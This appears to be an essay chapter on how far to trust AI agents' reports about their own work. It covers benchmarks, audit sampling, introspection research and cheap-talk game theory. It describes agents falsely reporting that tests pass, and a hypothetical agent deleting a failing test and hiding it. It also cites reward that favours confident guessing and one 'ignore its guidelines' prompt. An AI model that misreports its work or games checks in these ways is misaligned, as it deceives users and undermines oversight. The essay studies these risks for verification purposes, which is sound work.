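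### Benchmarks of short factual questions

A developer without a record of their own can find plenty of published figures, but most of them concern general knowledge. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,000 short questions, such as where David Hibbett took his first degree. The researchers cut it down from an older OpenAI test of 4,326 questions by removing duplicates and faulty answers and favouring questions that leading models got wrong. Models took the test without web search or other tools, and another model graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

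Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.3% of the questions correct, and GPT-5 had 50.9%. Claude Opus 4 had only 19.2%, but it attempted just 35.5% of the questions. When it answered, it was right 54.1% of the time, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro (55.9%). Ranking the models by overall accuracy would badly mislead a user who wanted to know how far to believe an answer a model chose to give.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measured this choice directly in *AA-Omniscience*. They asked each model 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, again without tools, and told it to answer only if confident. Besides accuracy, they reported a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it did not get right. This works like a miss rate in which the unfavourable fact is the model's ignorance and a wrong answer counts as failing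 to report it.

GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 44% of the answers GPT-5 gave were right, compared with about 42% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The smaller model withheld a much larger share of its bad answers, but it had far more of them to begin with. In the test-suite example too, a low miss rate can't make up for a high enough rate of failure.

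Newer models do better. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, the highest accuracy is 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) and the lowest hallucination rate is 4% (Gemini 4 Argon). Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2025.

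All these tests select hard questions. So does the knowledge test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which uses questions about facts that Wikipedia supports and keeps only those that are still hard for models. An accuracy of 55% on such a test doesn't mean that a model gets nearly half of people's everyday questions wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, uses easy questions, such as primary-school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles. It asks each question many times and gives credit only if every answer is correct. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of the groups of easy questions. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question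 correctly has only about a 92% chance of doing so eight times in a row.

Chatbots have similar lapses on everyday questions about current affairs. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The answers were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, but they changed from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others, in an equally confident tone.

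Calibration tests compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy over many answers. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, about a test of expert-level questions, lists GPT-5 with 25% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%, meaning that its stated confidence typically differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Faulty answer keys may account for part of this, as the article cites an investigation suggesting that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions may be wrong. The calibration figure is also from 2025 and from questions chosen to be too hard for the models, so it is poor evidence about a current agent that says it is "90% sure" a function is unused.

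None of these benchmarks measures reports about a system's own work. The answers to their questions, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, are mostly in the training text, but the result of a test run this morning is not. Reporting that result is much easier than answering the benchmark questions if the agent has it in its context, but otherwise the agent has nothing to recall. Haas and colleagues found that scores on their questions became nearly perfect once the models could use tools, so even for the same questions, a score applies only to the conditions of the test.

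The benchmarks also differ from ordinary work in how much a model loses by answering honestly. Jackson and colleagues told models that giving no answer was better than giving a wrong one. A coding agent often has no such instruction, and admitting that the tests fail means admitting that it hasn't done the job. For the calculation above, the developer needs the failure rate and the miss rate on their own kind of task, and a general knowledge score doesn't provide either rate.

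### Estimating the miss rate by sampling

A developer can estimate the miss rate without checking every task by drawing a random sample from all the tasks the agent has finished, whatever it reported, and independently checking how each one turned out. The estimate is the number of failures in the sample that the agent reported as successes, divided by the total number of failures in the sample.

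The sample has to be random. If the developer audits only the tasks on which the agent admitted failure, the miss rate will always be zero. Auditing only the reports that users complained about leaves out the false ones that nobody noticed. For this reason, Yang and colleagues' collection of disputed claims can't yield a miss rate.

Suppose the developer audits 300 random tasks. At a failure rate of 5%, about 15 will be failures, and only those provide evidence about the miss rate. If the agent's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it admits all 15 is (1 − *m*)¹⁵. That chance is about 5% when *m* is 18%, so if the agent did admit all 15, the developer could rule out only miss rates above about 18% at 95% confidence.

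The same audit is much more reassuring about overall accuracy. Finding no false reports in 300 means, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of all reports are false. This is consistent with the 18% figure, because an agent that fails on 5% of tasks and hides 18% of those failures makes a false report on about 0.9% of its tasks.

Tighter limits take many more audits:

| Failures found, all admitted | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Random audits needed at a 5% failure rate |
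| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% | 300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 600 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,180 |
| 299 | 1% | 5,980 |

If the agent had admitted only eight of the 15 failures, the estimated miss rate would be 47%, but anything from about 21% to 73% would be plausible. The number of failures also varies by chance, and a sample of 300 could easily contain only ten.

A miss rate as high as 18% may still be acceptable. If 5% of tasks fail and the system reports 18% of those failures as successes, less than 1% of its reports of success are false. Accepting a report with $1,000 at stake would then cost about $9 on average, well below the $20 cost of a check. But if 30% of tasks failed, with the same miss rate, about 7% of reports of success would be false and accepting one would cost about $72 on average. So a clean audit of 300 easy tasks can justify accepting reports on similar tasks, but it doesn't settle whether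 to accept them on harder ones.

The developer could collect failures with less work by planting faults. It could give the agent 59 tasks that can't succeed, such as a job with a test that no correct program would pass, and count how many times the agent reports success. This would replace more than a thousand random audits if the agent reported planted failures just as it reports natural ones. But it may not, because a planted fault may be unusually easy to notice, or the agent may respond differently to something that looks like a test. Comparing the result with a small random audit would help detect such a difference.

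These calculations also assume that the failures are independent. If one broken server caused all 15, the agent's 15 admissions are closer to a single piece of evidence. An audit goes out of date when the agent or its work changes. Axios suggests that people may stop checking altogether once AI systems are accurate often enough. A developer who does that won't be able to tell when the old record stops applying, so it makes sense to keep auditing a small random share of reports while presuming the rest true.

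### Agreement between copies of one model

Asking a second agent whether the tests pass adds confidence only if it catches failures that the first agent missed. The first agent missed 25 of the original 50 failures. If the second also misses half of all failures, independently of the first, an average of only 12.5 will get past both. When both report success, they will then be right 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for one agent alone. But if the second agent misses exactly the same failures as the first, all 25 still get through and the figure stays at 97.4%.

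For two copies of one model, this rate may be high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked small models for the same rough numerical estimates. Each model's answers to a question varied at random around an average that was itself inaccurate. Averaging many answers removes the random variation but not the error they share.

Even different models share many errors. In the same study, the average errors of two different models on a question had a correlation of about 0.65, using measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Independent errors would have a correlation of zero. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

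*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Choosing better models may not prevent shared errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

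These studies concern knowledge and estimates, so their figures don't apply directly to reports of test runs. But two copies of a model have the same training and so, presumably, the same tendency to write "all tests pass" after an account of a finished repair. If the second copy reads only the first one's summary, it also starts with any mistakes in that summary.

Disagreement between reports is more useful than agreement. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the leading models almost always got an easy question right at least once, though not always on every attempt, so many of their errors varied between attempts. Asking again would expose some of these errors. If one copy reports that the tests pass and another reports that two fail, the developer has a good reason to open the log.

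A second copy can also add evidence by running the test suite again. The developer can then read the test program's output instead of relying on either copy's account of it.

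## Whether the system has access to the fact it reports

An agent sometimes reports a failure as a success because the test result never influenced the report. The miss rate doesn't explain such errors. A system has access to a fact if the fact has some causal influence on what the system reports about it. Without access, even a sincere report is not evidence of the fact.

A system's reports may usually be true even if it has no access to the facts it reports. If an agent writes "all tests pass" at random, without reading any test output, its reports are no evidence that the tests passed. But if all tests pass in 95% of its jobs, about 95% of those reports will be true, and a developer could easily mistake it for a well-informed agent.

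Reports can be true more often than average without depending on the facts they describe. If an agent writes "all tests pass" mainly after short jobs, and short jobs usually succeed, its reports of success will be true more often than jobs succeed overall. But a developer who already knows that the job was short learns nothing more from the report.

### Reference and causation

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets out two conditions that a machine's statement about itself must meet to count as evidence for what it reports. She developed them for statements about consciousness, but they also apply to statements about work.

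The reference condition requires the "I" in a report to refer to the system that produces the report. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper knows that someone with a torn sack of sugar is making a mess but doesn't realise that he is that person. Coding agents that share a log can make a similar mistake. If one agent runs the tests, and another reads the log entry and writes "I ran the tests", the second agent has described the first one's work as its own.

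The causation condition requires the reported state to play a part in producing the report, so that the report would have been different if the state had been different and the question the same. A tape of someone saying that it is raining has the same words as a live report, but a listener can't learn today's weather from it. A report can meet the condition and still be inaccurate.

A developer can directly test whether a model has access to the facts it reports about its work. The developer can take a finished session, change "0 failed" to "2 failed" in the recorded test output, and have the model write its closing message again. This needs several repetitions because a model can write different messages from identical text. If the altered output makes no difference to the messages, the model wasn't using it. This tests only the last step, from the log to the report. To test the whole process,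 the developer can give the agent the same job with a fault planted in the program, which also shows whether the agent runs the tests at all.

### The text in front of the model

A model has access to facts about its work mainly through the text it receives, especially the log of commands and their output. This text can be incomplete or out of date. The agent may never run the tests, or may edit the program again after running them. A tool that returns only the last hundred lines of a long output drops any earlier error message. In long sessions, Codex replaces earlier text with a shorter version that may also omit a failure, which can then no longer influence the report.

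In all these cases an honest agent can write "all tests pass" and be wrong. Asking the agent whether it is sure helps only if that leads it to run the tests again. Otherwise it bases its second answer on the same incomplete text. The developer has to find out what that text contained.

Even a complete log gives the model no special authority about its own work. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models' self-reports rest on public text that could equally support judgements about another system. A model that reads a log can be wrong about whose actions the log records, whereas people who notice that they are in pain can't be wrong about whose pain it is. Zakharova also cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch's point that each step of a chatbot conversation is a separate processing event, and that the computing may be spread across several data centres.

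She concludes that current models don't introspect, meaning they don't know their own mental states in the direct way people do. A developer can accept this and still use a model's report of a test run, because a model can read a log correctly without having written it. But then the developer could give the same log to a different model and expect an equally well-informed answer.

### What training stored

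Some facts about a system never appear in its log. A model asked for its own name has to rely on its instructions, if they include the name, or on what it learned in training. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) says that the statement "I am GPT-4o" probably comes from the prompt or from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), so it is not evidence that the model can examine itself.

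Stored facts can be out of date or belong to another system. Most training text was written before the model existed, so any AI models it describes are usually earlier ones. Developers can add dialogues in which the assistant gives the right name, but if they also include answers written by another company's assistant, the model may learn that assistant's name too. A model that learned to say it can't browse the web may repeat this in a session where the software has given it a browser. A model that makes such a mistake needn't be concealing anything, because the correct answer may have had no influence on what it wrote.

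Šekrst traced where self-descriptions come from in Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers have published intermediate versions. She ran the same forty test items on 66 checkpoints (versions saved during pretraining, the first stage of training) and on three later stages of OLMo 2, producing about 90,000 continuations. She also counted phrases in four bodies of training text.

The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a collection that closely resembles OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that OLMo 2's developers used after pretraining.

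The models' behaviour changed at the same stage. Only 62 of 42,500 continuations by the smaller Pythia model contained a first-person description of an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. OLMo 2 produced 765 such descriptions during pretraining, but 74% of them came when it was prompted to continue a story about a chatbot. Training on the example dialogues then raised the share of all continuations containing such descriptions from 1.8% to 31.1%. Those dialogues contained only about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in pretraining.

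The finished OLMo 2 model didn't describe itself consistently. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers, but it said yes in 19 of 25 when she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. In 24 of 25 diary entries written "as yourself", it described a human day, with activities such as walking by a river or jogging in a park. When she removed the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of continuations that described an AI in the first person fell from 33.8% to 5.2%.

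Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. The people who compare answers during training can't see the model's internal states, so if a denial were false, nothing in the process would correct it. She grants that this argument doesn't weaken the case of sceptics who never relied on a model's denials. But a company can't cite its own model's denials as confirmation that the model isn't conscious.

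One of the phrases she counted, "I don't have access", often appears in statements about settings. It occurs about 100 times per billion tokens in Dolma and 729 times per billion in the example dialogues. A model may therefore write that it has no access to a website because assistants in its training dialogues often wrote such things, whether or not the software allows access in the current session.

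The models in this study are small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they had much less training as assistants than leading commercial systems. Šekrst doesn't claim to have shown that no internal state influences their reports. People also learn their words for feelings from others, but there is independent evidence that human reports vary with the states they describe. She concludes that these models' reports have not met the causation condition, and that anyone who cites the reports as evidence has to show that they meet it.

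Training might also store facts about a model's habits, such as how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine behavioural evaluations and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour under various conditions, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions followed its behaviour perfectly, and 0 that they didn't follow it at all.

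| Information given | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the question was about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured record under other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 for a different model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the question was about AI agents in general |

More information improved the predictions, but the models showed no special knowledge of themselves. When the models were given the exact test questions, the average of other models' predictions about *themselves* matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did. The average of the other models' measured behaviour matched it better still (0.53). The models also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with that of AI agents in general, and lack of access alone doesn't explain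 this.

The most advanced models did not describe themselves statistically significantly better than less advanced ones, though the results can't rule out a small improvement. In the multi-step agent tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, so their predictions may have been weak partly because long tasks are hard to forecast.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the calculation behind a single answer doesn't represent a habit that spans many situations. If they are right, a coding agent's statement "I always run the tests before I report" is weak evidence of what it usually does, even in a session whose log makes "I ran the tests" good evidence that it ran them. Counting how often past logs show it running the tests before reporting would be much better evidence of the habit.

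### Internal states during the computation

Other self-reports concern the calculation itself, such as why the model chose one repair over another. In principle, a language model can draw on the numbers it computed for earlier words, as well as on the words themselves, to answer such questions. But it can also answer without using those numbers. A developer who asks "Why did you delete that file?" will usually get a fluent reason, which the model may have composed afterwards from the log and from general knowledge of why programmers delete files. People do something similar. Šekrst cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people confidently report causes of their own behaviour when they can't have known the real ones.

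Binder and colleagues found early evidence that a model can use internal information to report on itself. They fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example whether their answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. This raised accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour and had it make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were about 17 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that it used information the second model couldn't get from that behaviour. But the ability didn't extend to questions unlike those in training.

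In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald warn that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model merely because the two differ in their training data or general tendencies. They compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the overall evidence as mixed on privileged access, meaning access that an outside observer lacks.

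Sampling temperature makes a cleaner test because it is a setting with a known value. It controls how randomly the software picks each token from the probabilities the model calculated. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan had Gemini, Google's model, write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. With a suitable prompt, it judged correctly at both settings. They count this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires only that the report is accurate and that a causal process connects it to the internal state.

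Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

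A repeat of the temperature experiment used four GPT-4 and Gemini models at 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2. The prompts asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature from sentences generated at the low and high ends of the range. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence.

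This failure occurs because the software normally applies the temperature after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the setting can influence the model's answer only through the words the software has already picked. Making the model more capable wouldn't by itself give it another way to detect the setting. Almost any model could report the temperature if the software wrote it into the instructions. Song and colleagues wouldn't count that as introspection, but a developer who only wants to know the setting doesn't need introspection. Song and colleagues' stricter definition matters when people want a model to tell them something that nobody else could find out as easily.

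Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model has access to its internal state by changing that state directly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, he added a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to the model's calculations, and then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Šekrst reports that Anthropic's Opus models noticed the added pattern about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false positives.

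These reports meet the causation condition to some extent, since Lindsey changed the state and the report sometimes changed with it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds that Lindsey's definition also requires the influence to stay inside the model, so a report doesn't count if the model guessed from its own earlier output that something was wrong. But if a model misses about four in five changes, its report that it noticed nothing unusual is very weak evidence that nothing happened.

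Atkinson and colleagues found that a model can act on a preference long before it can report it. Their main experiment on choosing for fictitious characters used a model with 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' hidden preferences, but the preferences it stated correlated at only about 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

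By then, the stored preferences had moved to earlier layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that produce words could use the preferences only once these were available early enough. Their experiments on a smaller model support this. When they restricted training to roughly the first quarter to half of its layers, its reports became much more accurate.

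They then tried to detect access without reading the reports. They made 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can distinguish the groups on average but can't show whether a particular model has access. Some of the accurate reporters with low scores may have produced correct reports through a process unrelated to how they made their choices.

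### Training on questions with checkable answers

Perez and Long propose training models to examine themselves. Developers would train a model on many questions about itself with known answers, such as whether it can access the internet, what kinds of input it accepts, or how accurately it answers questions on a given topic. They would then test it on categories of question left out of the training. If the model did well on categories quite different from those it had trained on, that would be some reason to believe its answers to questions nobody can check, including questions about desire or pain.

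A model could learn the right answers without examining itself. It might infer them from text about similar models, or write several trial answers and draw conclusions from those. Perez and Long therefore propose removing such text from the training data where possible and limiting how much the model can write before it answers. They also propose training a control model on similar questions that aren't about itself, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" in place of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" The difference between the two models' later answers would indicate how much training on questions about itself had contributed.

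Perez and Long present this as a proposal that might fail, and later experiments give limited support to the hope that success will carry over from the trained questions to others. Binder and colleagues reported failure on unfamiliar questions. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the gains didn't extend broadly to other behaviours or to other ways of asking. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before training.

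A model can also answer correctly without having access to the fact it reports. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites Morris and Plunkett's concern that a model's report about an internal state may be accurate without depending on that state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary training on correct self-reports produced this kind of "causal bypass". The researchers fixed it by intervening on the model during training. They worked with simple internal signals whose causal role they could verify, so the method may be difficult to apply to an explanation of why an agent chose a particular repair.

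Atkinson and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because training on choices alone eventually produced accurate reports. But the transfer was from making choices to describing those same choices, in a narrow setting with simple numerical preferences. Perez and Long's proposal depends on transfer between quite different kinds of question.

The same test would be useful for ordinary work. A developer could train an agent to report correctly which files it changed, then check its reports of test results without training it on those. If those reports are also accurate, that would justify some confidence in reports that are harder to check, such as whether the agent considered a simpler repair. Until an agent has passed a test like this, its accuracy about files is little reason to believe its explanations.

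### The five kinds of self-report in order of access

The five kinds of self-report have different routes, and some routes are more dependable than others. The usual order, from best access to worst, is:

| Kind of self-report | Usual route | What commonly breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Actions taken | The log of commands | A shortened log, or another agent's entries |
| 2. Results of work | The output of a test or other check | No check, incomplete output, or changes made after the check |
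| 3. Settings and identity | The instructions and list of tools, or else training | A setting missing from the text, or outdated or borrowed facts from training |
| 4. Knowledge and confidence | Searches in the log, stored knowledge and internal signals | An incomplete search, or confidence learned on a different kind of question |
| 5. Internal states | Only the calculation itself | An explanation composed afterwards from visible text |

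An agent usually has better access to its actions than to their results, because the software normally logs each command as the agent issues it but logs a result only if the agent runs a suitable check. Access to settings varies the most. An agent may have excellent access to its list of tools but none to its temperature setting. Statements of confidence often draw on several sources. For example, "I am 90% sure that nothing else uses this function" may rest on a search of the code, but the 90% also depends on how well the model judges what the search could have missed.

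The order has exceptions, because access depends on the particular fact. A network permission stated in the instructions is easier to report correctly than the result of a test whose output a tool has cut short. Developers can also improve access by putting the model's name and version in the instructions, and by having the software run the tests after the last edit and give the agent the full output before it writes its closing message.

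## How incentives change what a report is worth

An agent with the full test output in its context can still write a false report if training rewarded similar reports or if a false report serves one of the agent's goals. A user who applies Hume's caution about witnesses with a stake in their testimony needs to know what could give an AI system such a stake and which of its statements that would affect.

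### Three sources of incentive divergence

The most common incentive for false reports is reward that favours looking successful. A system can then make false reports without aiming to deceive, because a false statement can score well.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why chatbots guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".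 Tuning models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

One of the nine, SWE-bench, scores only whether a model's code repair passes the tests, so an agent trained only to raise this score is not penalized for reporting success when the outcome is in doubt. Human graders can make this worse because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones. A reward model trained to imitate their judgements learns the same preference and applies it when scoring.

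A system might also pursue a goal that its developers don't share. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines one way this could happen, goal misgeneralisation. The system meets the developers' objective as well as possible during training, but in new conditions it competently pursues a different goal that led to the same behaviour in training. For example, an agent might learn to aim at a green "build passed" label instead of working code. In a real project, it might then delete the one failing test to turn the label green. If it reported this truthfully, the user would restore the test, so a false report would serve the agent's goal.

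Finally, the company that trains a system may have different interests from the people who use it. It may profit if users believe they need the most expensive plan, or that the system keeps no copy of their files. More effective training wouldn't correct the system's answers to such questions, because the company decides what to reward. Manzini and colleagues discuss cases in which people can't judge the motives of those they deal with, such as hospital staff. They describe an argument that people should then rely on outside assurances, such as certification and regulation, especially where interests could conflict. For a question about stored files, a contract or an independent audit is better evidence than the system's own answer.

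### What a costless message can convey

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) compares a doctor's framed diploma, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend. A doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties, and a celebrity may lose some reputation if the product works badly. Leaving a telephone message costs almost nothing, and the caller can say anything, whether or not it is true. An AI agent's closing message resembles the telephone message, unless someone penalizes false ones.

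*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what "cheap talk" can convey. In its model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The talk is called cheap because the message affects the sender only through the receiver's response.

Suppose an agent has reviewed some share of a long list of files, and before the report the user considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The user has to decide what share to treat as reviewed, and the user's loss is the square of the error. The agent's loss is also squared, but it is smallest when the user's figure is higher than the true share by *b*, the bias. With a bias of 0.1, an agent that has reviewed 50% of the files does best if the user assumes 60%.

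Exact reports can't last in this game. If the user believed them, the agent would add 10 points. The user would learn to subtract 10 points, and the agent would then do better by adding more. Crawford and Sobel showed that in any equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the scale divides into intervals and each message reveals only which interval the fact lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected incorrect statements in part of the original proof, and the result still holds.

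With two messages, the dividing point *c* follows from a short calculation. After the lower message, the user assumes the middle of the lower interval, *c*/2. After the higher one, the user assumes (1 + *c*)/2. An agent exactly at the dividing point must have no preference between the two, so the figure it prefers, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = (1 − 4*b*)/2

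When the agent wants the user to assume a share 10 percentage points above the true one (*b* = 0.1), the cutoff between its two messages is 30% (*c* = 0.3). The agent can usefully report "less than 30% reviewed", after which the user assumes 15%, or "more than 30% reviewed", after which the user assumes 65%. An agent that has reviewed 20% would like the user to assume 30%. That is closer to 15% than to 65%, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate and sends the lower message.

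By the same reasoning, with more messages each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. For *N* intervals, these increases add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must be below 1, the length of the scale, to leave room for the lowest interval, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest *N* that meets this condition. With a bias of 0.1, the total is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so only two are possible. With a bias of 0.25, the total is exactly 1 for two messages, so no informative message is possible.

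| Bias | Most messages possible | Reduction in the user's average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | None |

These figures describe the most informative equilibrium. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which messages are unrelated to the facts and the user ignores them.

A user who understands the bias is not misled on average, since the figure they settle on is the true average for that message. But they lose detail, mostly in favourable reports. With a bias of 0.1, the lower message places the share within a 30-point range, and the higher one within a 70-point range. An agent's claim to have done most of the work is thus much vaguer than its admission that it did little, even when both are honest within the rules of the game.

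### Simple matters in the same game

Test results and file names don't vary smoothly, and this affects how precisely a biased sender can report them. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of notes from a game theory course at MIT, gives an example with only four possible facts: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. When the four are equally likely, a sender with a small bias can report exactly, because the smallest possible exaggeration is a quarter of the scale. With a bias of 0.1, that exaggeration overshoots what the sender wants by 0.15, while the truth falls short by only 0.1. On a continuous scale, the same bias allowed only two vague messages.

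A question with a yes-or-no answer is the extreme case. On the same scale, with failure at 0 and success at 1, the sender reports truthfully as long as the bias is below one half, so a small bias does no harm to reports on a simple matter. Above one half, the sender would report success whatever had happened, and the user would learn nothing from the report. This is the situation of an agent that does better whenever the user believes the tests passed, unless false reports have bad consequences for it.

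### Where a trained model departs from the assumptions

In the game, the sender works out how the receiver will respond and chooses the best message. A language model may not do this. It may report truthfully because training disposed it to, even when a falsehood would have gone unnoticed, or it may exaggerate when doing so brings no benefit. The theory describes the behaviour that reward would favour if training had run its full course, and an actual model may behave differently.

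*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews relaxed versions of the game in which lying makes the sender worse off, some senders are always honest, or some receivers believe whatever they hear. In one of these, senders exaggerate, but a penalty for lying or the presence of credulous receivers allows their messages to reveal the facts fully, provided that the scale has no upper limit. A reader who knows how much everyone exaggerates can then correct for it. "All tests pass" is already at the top of its scale, so if an agent writes it after both complete successes and near misses, a reader can't tell which occurred.

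The user also doesn't know the system's bias. Companies rarely publish what they rewarded, and even they may not know what goal a system learned. A user who assumes there is no bias will take "the review is complete" literally, even if the agent uses that phrase whenever more than 30% has been reviewed. The game also assumes that the sender knows the fact, which requires access to it. The game is played only once, so the sender has no reputation to lose.

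Work reports differ from cheap talk mainly in that a reader can often check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to games in which the receiver can verify information, so the sender can withhold it but can't lie. An agent's report of whether it deleted a file is close to the verifiable end if a log exists and somebody might read it, while its explanation of why it deleted the file is close to cheap talk.

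### How often someone has to check

Suppose a false report of success earns the system *g* more than the truth if nobody detects it, and *f* less if somebody does. If the chance of a check is *p*, and a check always exposes the falsehood, lying earns (1 − *p*)*g* − *pf* more than the truth on average. Telling the truth therefore earns more when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *f*).

If the penalty for lying equals the gain from it, someone has to check more than half of the reports to make honesty the better choice. If the penalty is nine times the gain, checking just over 10% is enough. If there is no penalty beyond losing the gain, no amount of checking makes honesty the better choice, since even certain detection only makes lying and honesty equally good.

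Imperfect checks must be run more often. If a check catches only 70% of falsehoods, a penalty equal to the gain requires checks on more than 71% of reports, compared with 50% for perfect checks. If the penalty is only a quarter of the gain, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80%, which these checks couldn't achieve even if run on every report.

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that uses the same arithmetic. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*. It would get one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose six points on average by guessing. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of a mistake is below 10%, the same figure as for a false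 report with a penalty nine times the gain. Ordinary grading has no penalty for mistakes, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

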